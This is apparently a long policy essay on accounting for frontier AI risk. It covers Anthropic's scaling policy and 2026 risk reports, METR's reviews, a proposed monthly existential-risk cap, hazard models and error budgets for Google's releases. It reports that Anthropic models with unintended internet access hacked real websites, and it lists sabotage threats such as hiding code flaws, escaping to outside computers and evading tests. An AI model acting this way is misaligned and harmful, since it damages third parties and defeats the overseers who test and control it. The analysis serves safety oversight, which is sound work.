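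An audit of this size also provides little evidence about rare cases. Suppose the system fails on 15% of tasks from a group that accounts for 1% of all tasks, and on 2% of the rest. An audit of 400 tasks would pass the system 85% of the time. deVadoss calculates that the auditor would need about 31,200 tasks in total to check that group separately with the same method. If an action would be catastrophic even once in a million tasks, a sealed audit would probably miss it, and if the audit did catch it, the harm would already have happened. Labs have to look for such actions in artificial tests, where the system's ability to recognize that it is being tested remains a problem.

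## Anthropic's risk reports: a periodic account without a running total

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report in which it assesses the catastrophic risk from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. These reports are probably the closest any frontier lab comes to a regular public account of the risks it takes. Anthropic's safety policy contains no error budget or harm budget.

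### What the policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary. Before February 2026, it committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, arguing that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the industry, Anthropic recommends that developers provide "a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, but it doesn't specify a maximum probability.

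Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, each report covers every model that Anthropic offers to the public on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that could pose significantly more risk than those in earlier reports, including any that do large-scale research autonomously. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis. It must do the same for a significantly riskier internal model within 30 days of recognising the risk.

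Each report assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, first for each threat and then overall. It also reviews past lapses in safeguards and past decisions to use new models internally. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve the report and decide whether to go ahead with development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, normally see the report afterwards. The report needs their approval only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

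The policy requires outside review when a report both covers a "highly capable" model, one past the policy's threshold for automating AI research, and omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can request a review in other cases. It also approves the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive an almost complete report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

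Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it does |
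| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A harm budget becomes more restrictive as a company uses it up. The first commitment in the table instead lapses when a rival catches up, even though Anthropic's models are no safer. If that rival has weak safeguards, the second commitment doesn't apply either. Anthropic could still pause, but the policy would not require it.

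### From eight claims to one word

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes the company's models as of 15 July. One section covers misaligned models that sabotage an organisation from within. It lists eight ways this could happen, such as undermining safety research, hiding flaws in code to help later models, or escaping to outside computers. The section focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release.

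Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that its safeguards fail to prevent. It divides misalignment that arises naturally into three kinds. For each kind, the risk is the probability that it exists, multiplied by the expected harm if it does, multiplied by the share of that harm that safeguards miss. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the claims that fill in these terms:

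| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Low expected harm (claim 2) | Likely (claim 5) |
| Unknown, and present in many situations | Very unlikely to exist (claim 3) | Somewhat likely (claim 6) |
| Unknown, and present only in particular situations | Low expected harm, with less confidence (claim 4) | Likely (claim 5) |

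Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving without leaving evidence. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat, and claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Anthropic concluded that the claims implied a "very low" risk from the three kinds in the table, but it had become less certain, so it rated that risk "low". It also rated overall misalignment risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

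Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it searched its old records after similar events at OpenAI. Anthropic says that in one incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make a simulation seem less likely, the model still attacked. Anthropic considered the behavior misaligned but narrow, because the models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been set.

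Mowshowitz's main objection is that several claims assume Anthropic would notice misbehaviour, and in this case it did not notice for some time. He also rejects claim 6, arguing that a company that has failed to detect widespread misalignment is unlikely to have protected itself against it. He still agrees with the overall rating of "low".

Readers can accept every claim and still reach very different estimates of the risk. In the second row of the table, for example, one reader might think there is a 0.1% chance that such misalignment exists, a 10% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe without safeguards, and a 30% chance that the safeguards would fail. The risk is then 0.003%. Another reader might choose 5%, 50% and 45%, which gives 1.1%, nearly 400 times as much. Both could reasonably describe the misalignment as "very unlikely" and its prevention as "somewhat likely".

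The claims also depend on each other. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledges many of them would fail if claim 1 were false. Similarly, a shared cause can disable both of a nuclear plant's generators. Suppose claim 1 has a 90% chance of being true, and that the risk is 0.01% if it is true and 2% if it is false. The average risk is then about 0.21%, and some 96% of it comes from the case where claim 1 is false. Checking the other seven claims more carefully would therefore do little to reduce the average.

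### Does anyone carry the risk forward?

Anthropic's definition adds risk across models, because it covers all the harm from the models in question as of one date. On its policy page, Anthropic also says the reports quantify risk across all its deployed models, but the misalignment assessment states its conclusion as a word instead of a number. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to add one report's risk to the next report's or to limit the total. The August report's table of contents lists an overall assessment of misalignment risk and a section on looking forward, but no section on the risk accumulated since February.

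A running total would also need a rule for harms that occur after the period a report covers. If Mythos 5 had corrupted a later model's training data in June, the harm might not occur until the following year. The August report should include that risk because the model had already acted. If the next report included it again, adding the two reports together would count the risk twice, but if Anthropic considered only the models then in use, the next report might miss it. The simplest rule would be to assign each risk to the period in which the model acted, regardless of when the harm might occur.

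Anthropic would also need to correct old entries. Its bioweapon classifiers, which are meant to block dangerous help, did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the August report. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it published its first report in February. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it later revised its assessment of basic chemical and biological weapons, but still rated the risk no higher than "low".

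With a numerical budget, such a correction would change how much risk a lab may still take. Suppose a lab has a 1% limit for the year and records a risk of 0.1% in its first report. If it later finds that the risk was really 0.3%, it has 0.7% left for the rest of the year instead of 0.9%. Under Anthropic's policy, the company must describe the lapse and what it meant for the overall risk, but past risk doesn't reduce the risk it may take next.

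### What METR could see, and when

The evaluation group METR reviewed parts of both reports. Its most important findings concern the threshold for automated research, which also helps determine when outside review is compulsory. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automation. In the policy's example, if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at double the pace multiplies it by 81.

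The published estimates of this acceleration changed quickly during 2026:

| Date | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public report | Below 2 |
| August | Anthropic's private report | Just below 2, but plausibly above it |
| Late September | Anthropic's description of Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| 5 November | METR | About 2 |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two August versions and reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The September figure comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

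METR's own estimate followed an 11-week investigation with about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said those models might have crossed the threshold by then.

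Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further and concludes that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Cotra quotes Anthropic's S-1, its filing with US regulators before selling shares to the public, in which the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its amended S-1 of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

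The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, so Anthropic could defend either answer in August. But Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and therefore whether this trigger for outside review applies. In a clinical trial, by contrast, the sponsor can't wait for its own verdict on the results before showing them to the data monitoring committee.

Anthropic also changed the threshold while approaching it, clarifying the definition in April and revising it in July. Under the July version, a steady pace of progress doesn't count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. This may be a sensible clarification, since the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration. But a trial committee would be suspicious of a sponsor that redefined its stopping boundary as the data came in. Mowshowitz expects labs to change thresholds whenever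 crossing one seems harmless, and argues that they should need a much stronger reason than that.

METR's reviews came too late to affect the decisions they examined. In May, METR (2026) found that the research section of February's report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a small survey of staff, and it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's reviews of the August report appeared in October and November. By the November review, 16 weeks had passed since the report's coverage date, and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5.

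Reporting is also slow compared with development. Anthropic could start using a new model the day after a coverage date and not discuss it in a risk report for about seven months, unless the model was risky enough to need a separate analysis. If the pace of progress has doubled, those seven months contain as much progress as 14 months did before.

METR's access improved over the year, but the public still can't check most of the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), used only the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. For the November investigation, Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted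 most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up.

A trial committee also keeps its evidence secret while the trial runs, but it works from a charter and can recommend stopping. METR was independent enough to disagree with Anthropic in public, which is valuable. But it reviewed the evidence after Anthropic had made its decisions, and no agreed result would have obliged Anthropic to pause. Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not used its power to request a review of the August report. A stronger version of the policy could require a review before each major deployment and let the trust delay deployment on the reviewers' advice.

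### Limits on capability and limits on risk

Most AI companies base their safety policies on capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguish these from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. A company can test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon more easily than it can estimate the chance of an attack.

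Capability thresholds don't limit cumulative risk, however. Suppose a lab releases ten models that each add 0.1% to the chance of an attack. Together they add about 1%, but none of them reaches the threshold. If the lab then releases ten models above the threshold, the tenth needs only the same safeguards as the first.

A threshold can still delay a particular release. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. That precaution is useful, but OpenAI can't use it to work out how many models with slightly weaker capabilities it can safely release in a year.

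The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires companies that sign it to define in advance what risk is acceptable. They must apply these criteria, with a safety margin, to each large-scale risk from a model and to the model's overall risk, and may go ahead only if those risks are acceptable. They must set measurable tiers based on capabilities and may add estimates of risk, but they choose the limits themselves. The Code has them assess each model's risk separately, so it does not specify how much risk they may add through successive models.

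Few companies have filled that gap voluntarily. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and one of the most common failings was the lack of a numerical risk tolerance. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but the new version doesn't include one either.

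### Words or numbers

The best argument for verbal ratings is that nobody has a trusted way to calculate the numbers. Anthropic said in August that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in capability. METR has found that staff surveys about AI's effect on research are hard to calibrate. A probability calculated from such evidence could make a dangerous release seem authorised. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's formula as true by definition, but doesn't know how anyone could add up the expected harm.

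Verbal ratings can be hard to compare even from one report to the next. In April, Anthropic judged that the risk had risen with Mythos Preview but kept the rating at "very low". When it later introduced Mythos 5, it wrote that alignment risk "remains" low, which a reader could easily have taken to mean that nothing had changed. In its August report, Anthropic then presented "low" as an increase from February's "very low".

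The larger problem is that ratings of "low" can't be summed across periods. If "low" means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per six-month period, the chance over ten periods, or five years, is at most 1%. If it means 2%, the five-year chance is about 18%, assuming that each 2% is the risk given no earlier catastrophe. The policy doesn't define the words numerically or specify the period they cover, so neither interpretation is clearly wrong.

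Anthropic could keep the words and attach a probability range to each. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this for its forecasts, where "very unlikely" means at most 10%. A 10% chance of catastrophe would be enormous, so an AI lab would need a much finer scale. For example, "very low" could mean up to 0.01% over six months, and "low" could mean between 0.01% and 0.1%. A lab that would tolerate a total of 0.5% over five years could then accept only five "low" ratings in its ten half-yearly reports, even if the other five periods carried no risk.

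The ranges would still depend on judgement, and a lab would have an incentive to choose the lower one. But an outside reviewer could argue that a risk belonged in the higher range, and anyone could calculate how much of the budget that would use.

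## A proposed cap on existential risk per month

Anthropic's reports rate risk in words, so the ratings can't be added together. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed a numerical cap. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the US government could require each frontier company to incur less than 1% existential risk per month. Existential risk here means the chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future or dies out.

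### How the cap would work

The government would name several outside assessors with the same access to a company as its employees. Each would estimate the risk from the company's operations over a stated future period. The company's official figure would be a weighted average of these estimates, with the same weights for every company. Assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because nobody could correct the first failure.

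The cap is the last of four options, which run from the simplest to the most difficult:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models.
2. Minimum shares of computing power for customers (for example, 70%) and for published safety research (25%).
3. A ban on using recent models for AI research, such as any that finished training in the past nine months.
4. The cap on risk.

Lifland and colleagues consider the cap the best option in principle because the other three limit speed, which is only a rough proxy for danger. Under a cap, a company could lower its risk figure by withdrawing a misaligned model, paying for better monitoring or choosing safer but ten times less efficient algorithms. It could also move faster when it had strong evidence of safety.

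They also consider it the hardest to run, because an assessor has to judge a probability rather than check how a company uses its chips. Companies would press for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Bias would be hard to prove. Monthly assessments might also lead companies to neglect safety research that takes years to pay off.

The 1% comes from a worked example. Suppose AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and regulation could reduce that to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States. Spreading the 40% evenly over 18 months and three companies gives 0.95% per company per month. If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, the same total would allow 0.57% per company per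 month.

### What 1% a month adds up to

The formula for repeated releases also works for months. The table shows the results for one company that is at the limit every month and for three such companies, assuming that their risks in any one month are independent.

| Period | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 3% |
| 1 year | 11.4% | 30% |
| 18 months | 16.5% | 42% |
| 5 years | 45% | 84% |

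Lifland and colleagues call the 1% monthly limit "enormously high" and compare it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. The limit works out to about 14,000 times that rate per hour, for a far worse outcome. Keeping one company's total risk below 5% over five years would require a monthly limit of about 0.085%.

Published forecasts give another comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the median forecasts of four frontier AI models for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people. It also gives lower figures from a panel of experts, and cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all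 humans"* reports another estimate. The table spreads this estimate over ten years and Amodei's over 30.

| Forecast | Total | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| AI models, next 12 months | 0.01% | 0.0008% |
| AI models, to the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.009% |
| AI models, to the end of 2050 | 6% | 0.02% |
| Experts, to 2050 | 2% | 0.007% |
| Amodei | 25% | 0.08% |
| Anthropic researcher | 10% | 0.09% |
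| Lifland and colleagues, 18 months at full speed | 75% | 7.4% |

The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ, but the cap for a single company is 11 times the average rate behind a 10% risk per decade, and more than 100 times the AI models' rate up to 2030. The cap would have no effect before 2030 if those models are right, but would force a drastic change if the last row is right. Three companies at the limit would add up to 3% a month instead of 7.4%.

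### Why the hazard rate would not stay constant

Monthly risk can be well above its long-run average during a single year. If the whole 10% risk fell within 12 months, it would average 0.87% a month, which is almost the full cap for one company.

The AI models' forecasts imply that the rate of existential risk changes over time. It is 0.0008% a month for the first year, about 0.012% from then until the end of 2030, 0.024% over the next twenty years, and 0.012% for the rest of the century. These figures come from separate medians, so the exact pattern may not mean much, but a constant rate clearly doesn't fit the forecasts.

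In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models a much sharper rise, using a scenario built from Lifland and colleagues' example. The scenario divides the danger into two parts. State hazard comes from having a model of a given ability in use, so it grows with time. Step hazard comes from creating a more capable model, so it grows with the size of the increase in capability. At full speed, the combined hazard rate rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.20 at the end. (A hazard rate can exceed 1. A rate of 1.20 sustained for a month would give about a 70% chance of catastrophe.) Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

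In such a scenario, a cap would make no difference for a year and then become extremely hard to meet. Lifland and colleagues recognise this problem and say the maximum for any one month would have to be higher than the 1% average. Gan's version sets the monthly maximum at about 1.6% per company, which a lab working at full speed would exceed from the fourteenth month.

The rate also depends on what companies do. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and safeguard their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. His argument is consistent with his 25% estimate, which can be read as a forecast of the choices people will make. If he is right, a regulator should not treat a 1% risk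 as an unavoidable part of each month of AI development. A company that could reach 0.1% at little cost should do so, but a cap gives it no incentive to go below the limit.

### A monthly ceiling or a lifetime budget

A monthly ceiling has no memory: each month starts with the same allowance, whatever happened before. A lifetime budget carries every month's risk forward. The difference affects which plans a company may follow:

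| Plan | Ceiling of 1% a month | Lifetime budget of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every month | Allowed, reaching 45% in five years | Stops after 5 months |
| 0.2% every month | Allowed, reaching 11% in five years | Stops after 25 months |
| One month at 3%, then no further risk | Forbidden | Allowed |

The ceiling can also encourage delay that makes nobody safer. Suppose a new model carries 3% step hazard, and running the company's models adds 0.2% of state hazard per month. Building the model in one month would create a 3.2% risk and exceed the ceiling. Spreading the work over four months would bring the risk down to 0.95% a month, within the ceiling, but raise the total to 3.8%. The delay helps only if the company uses it to make the model safer.

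Gan likewise finds that a monthly ceiling limits total risk only loosely. Over the 30 months the scenario allows, the ceiling guarantees only that the chance of catastrophe stays below 77%. One policy that met the ceiling had a total risk of just 2% to 8%, depending on how productive safety research was, because its hazard was well under the limit in most months. Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the total directly.

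But should past risk count at all? Suppose two companies each want to release a model with the same benefits and a 2% risk. One has already taken 4% of risk and survived, while the other has taken none. A 5% lifetime budget stops the first and allows the second, even though the two releases are equally dangerous.

The case against counting past risk is that it is sunk. Let p be the risk of the next step, V the value of the future if the company proceeds safely, and W its value if the company holds back. Proceeding is better when

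(1 − p) × V > W

A comparison made before any risk was taken would multiply both sides by the 96% chance of surviving this far, so that factor cancels out. If every step was worth its risk, and the company counted all the costs and benefits correctly, then the whole series was worth it too, even if the many small risks add up to 45%.

The argument for a fixed total is that companies don't count risk correctly. They receive much of the benefit of a release while everyone bears the danger, and each new model can look like a special case. By setting the total in advance, a regulator commits itself to not making repeated exceptions. The total helps even when the risk estimates are wrong. If a company estimates the risk of each release at 0.2% when it is really 1%, case-by-case approval could continue indefinitely, but a 5% budget would end the series after 25 releases. The true cumulative risk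 would then be about 22%, which is much too high but still limited.

The sunk-risk argument seems right for an ideal decision-maker, but commitment matters more for a regulator dealing with companies that profit from each release. The regulator should still be able to change the total when it learns something new about the downsides of stopping, such as a rival's progress, but not because a company has used up its risk budget. In clinical trials, a similar rule lets researchers reschedule an interim analysis for any reason except the results.

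### When to take the risk

A total doesn't tell a company when to use it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers one lab that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more powerful. The hazard rate at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the best model, h is state hazard, k is step hazard per unit of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Knowledge reduces both kinds of hazard for every later model, so its timing matters. The main assumptions are:

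- The dangerous period lasts 18 months at full speed, and the lab's computing power doubles every six months.
- Capability research normally gets 50% of it, safety research 5% and customers 45%.
- Half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so doubling that share raises learning by only about a fifth.
- Safety knowledge never goes out of date, and the danger ends when the period does.
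- Customers may lose up to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth.

Gan then lets safety research take computing power from customers. Capability research keeps its half, so no model arrives later.

| Safety research's share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% early, then 5% | 52% |
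| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51% |

Early safety work does more good because it protects against almost all of the danger still to come. Customers also lose less from it, since the lab has less computing power and weaker models to offer them at that stage. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the best plan reduces it to 14%. In both cases, cumulative hazard falls by about half.

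Gan finds that once capability research uses more than 64% of computing power, slowing it is cheaper than making customers pay. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, although that figure includes free users and internal use.

Under the model, a lab should learn first and take most of its risk later. In the paper on risk ceilings, Gan tests a 12-month pause in which computing power moves from capability research to safety research. Starting the pause immediately cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. Lifland and colleagues would rather slow down late, when smarter AI systems can help with safety research, but Gan's results support this only under certain conditions. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, an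 immediate pause is still best. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless, it is best to start after about nine months, though waiting only lowers the remaining risk from 30% to 27%.

All these figures follow from assumptions, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which applies the same scenario to limits on AI development, treats 75% as the upper end of a range. The 25% figure comes from a 2022 forecast of AI takeover by 2100. The benefit of safety research is also an assumption. Gan chose its productivity so that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and nobody has measured the real value. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could increase the risk, because the lab would spend longer with dangerous models. In that case, minimum shares for customers and safety research that delayed the end by a year would raise the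 chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

### Can anyone make a sound safety case?

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against making the pace of AI development depend on safety cases, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would therefore rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would proceed dangerously with official approval.

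Westover also objects to rules that only block dangerous deployments. Thieves could steal a dangerous model, or the recipe for one, from a company with poor security before the company deploys it. Waiting to stop until a model is almost too dangerous is also risky, because the company may be less able to stop than it thinks. These objections are weaker against the August proposal, which covers a company's continuing operations as well as its releases. However, Lifland and colleagues admit that short-term assessments are bad at accounting for theft and copying by competitors.

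If assessors applied the cap strictly, a company without a sound safety case showing that its risk was below 1% would not be allowed to proceed. Westover worries that they would not be so strict, and the history of company thresholds makes this plausible. Westover prefers rules that leave less to judgement, such as banning the use of models less than six months old for AI research, or limiting the computing power that such research may use.

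Supporters of safety cases make a more modest claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that writing out an explicit argument helps developers and outsiders find weaknesses in a risk assessment. This can be true even if the argument fails to prove that the model is safe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agrees with Westover about the best way to slow down, but still wants the government to be able to block models. Contested judgements seem unavoidable, but Lifland thinks trusting companies to weigh their own risks is worse.

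The two positions are fairly close. The AI Futures Project published Westover's essay, and the project's August proposal already recommended starting with simpler limits. Because current safety cases are so weak, a cap is probably more useful for now as an extra reason to stop a company than as permission to continue.

### Whose estimate counts?

The forecasts above differ by a factor of thousands, and outside assessors might disagree as much. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.02%, 0.5% and 3%. The company would break the cap if regulators used the average, 1.17%, but would pass comfortably if they used the median, 0.5%. Because the average depends heavily on the highest estimate, using it would give a company a strong reason to want the most worried assessor replaced.

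Even the four AI models that the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same question gave answers from 1.5% to 7.5% for a catastrophe by 2050. Experience won't settle such disputes quickly. If one assessor puts the risk at 0.01% a month and another at 1%, a year without a catastrophe is only 1.13 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second. Assessors can't simply follow existing standards either, because most standards for managing AI risk date from before frontier models and deal with narrower systems, as Ziosi and colleagues point out.

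The government could limit manipulation by choosing the assessors, their weights and the method of averaging before it sees any estimates. It could also require each assessor to forecast smaller incidents, which happen often enough to show who is accurate. Neither step would prove that an estimate of catastrophic risk was right, but companies would find it harder to seek out a favourable one.

### Rivals abroad

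An American cap would not bind Chinese companies, so it couldn't limit the world's total risk. It might also give them time to catch up. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at four to eight months. But they estimate that China would need about a year to close the gap if US companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. They would relax the cap if China sped up and tighten it if China adopted similar rules.

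Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and this advantage becomes more valuable as AI systems do more of the research. The US might therefore lose little by slowing down, although Parrack considers ways the advantage could weaken, such as a failure of export controls.

A one-year lead may still be too short to meet a strict cap. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety work, so safety research would have to halve the hazard nearly six times. Even if the lab devoted all its computing power to that research, it would take 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the cap and the deadline.

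Competition between companies creates a similar problem within a country. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares racing labs with labs that follow a common rule. The rule reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 5.8%, or from 25% to 3.8% in the less dangerous version, but it does so by almost ending capability research.

Amodei also wants to slow AI development, but opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China for a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume research, but as slowly as it could without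 losing.

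## Applying the methods to a year of frontier model releases

An error budget is easier to try out on a real company than a cap on existential risk, because it needs only a list of releases and a test for each one, while a cap needs assessors who can agree on a probability. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is a demanding test case because Google released a dozen general-purpose language models in 2026, four of them in just over five weeks.

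### The calendar

| | Date | Model | How Google released it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Public preview |
| 2 | 3 March | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Public preview, full release on 7 May |
| 3 | 2 April | Gemma 4 | Open weights, which anyone can download |
| 4 | 19 May | Gemini 3.5 Flash | General release |
| 5 | 21 July | Gemini 3.6 Flash | General release |
| 6 | 21 July | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | General release |
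| 7 | 13 August | Gemini 3.7 Flash | General release |
| 8 | 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | General release |
| 9 | 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | General release |
| 10 | 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected users first, general release on 10 November |
| 11 | 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | General release |
| 12 | 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | General release |

The dates up to 13 October come from Google's release notes for developers, and most of the later dates come from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Carbon on 28 October as Google's strongest model.

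The table counts each language model once, on the day Google announced access for people outside the company. It leaves out models for images, speech, video, music and robotics, and separate versions for cybersecurity. Google made cybersecurity versions of 3.5 Flash, 3.8 Flash, Argon, Carbon and Neon, so including them would raise the count from 12 to 17.

Much less is public about what happens before a release. In July, 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reported that Google was developing its next generation of models with its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", but gave no start date. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* notes that Google did not disclose the sources of the usage data used to train its flagship model. The release notes are for customers and don't cover internal use. An outsider can therefore count Google's releases but not its training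 runs or internal deployments, and a regulator that wanted to include those would need the company's records.

Staged access is easier to follow. Google launched the Fairwind Program on 2 September. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes it as a way to give powerful models to a trusted group of customers, government agencies and security partners. *Google、最先端AIモデル「Gemini 4 Carbon」発表* (石井, 2026) reports that Carbon went first to some cyber-defence specialists and that Google planned to widen access through Fairwind. Google released Carbon generally 13 days after the announcement.

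### Dividing 5% among twelve releases

Suppose that Google had wanted at most a 5% chance of certifying even one unacceptable model during the year. It could have divided that error budget in at least three ways:

- **Equal shares.** Each of the 12 releases gets one twelfth.
- **Shrinking shares.** Release k gets 0.05/[k(k + 1)], the schedule that Wu and colleagues used for self-modifying systems.
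- **Calendar shares.** The budget becomes available at a steady rate through the year, and each release gets whatever has built up since the previous one. This is the simplest error-spending function.

| Release | Equal | Shrinking | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Pro | 0.42% | 2.5% | 0.68% |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.42% | 0.83% | 0.16% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.41% |
| 3.5 Flash | 0.42% | 0.25% | 0.64% |
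| 3.6 Flash | 0.42% | 0.17% | 0.43% |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.42% | 0.12% | 0.43% |
| 3.7 Flash | 0.42% | 0.089% | 0.32% |
| 3.8 Flash | 0.42% | 0.069% | 0.27% |
| 4 Argon | 0.42% | 0.056% | 0.56% |
| 4 Carbon | 0.42% | 0.045% | 0.21% |
| 4 Hydrogen | 0.42% | 0.038% | 0.21% |
| 4 Neon | 0.42% | 0.032% | 0.08% |
| Total | 5% | 4.6% | 4.4% |

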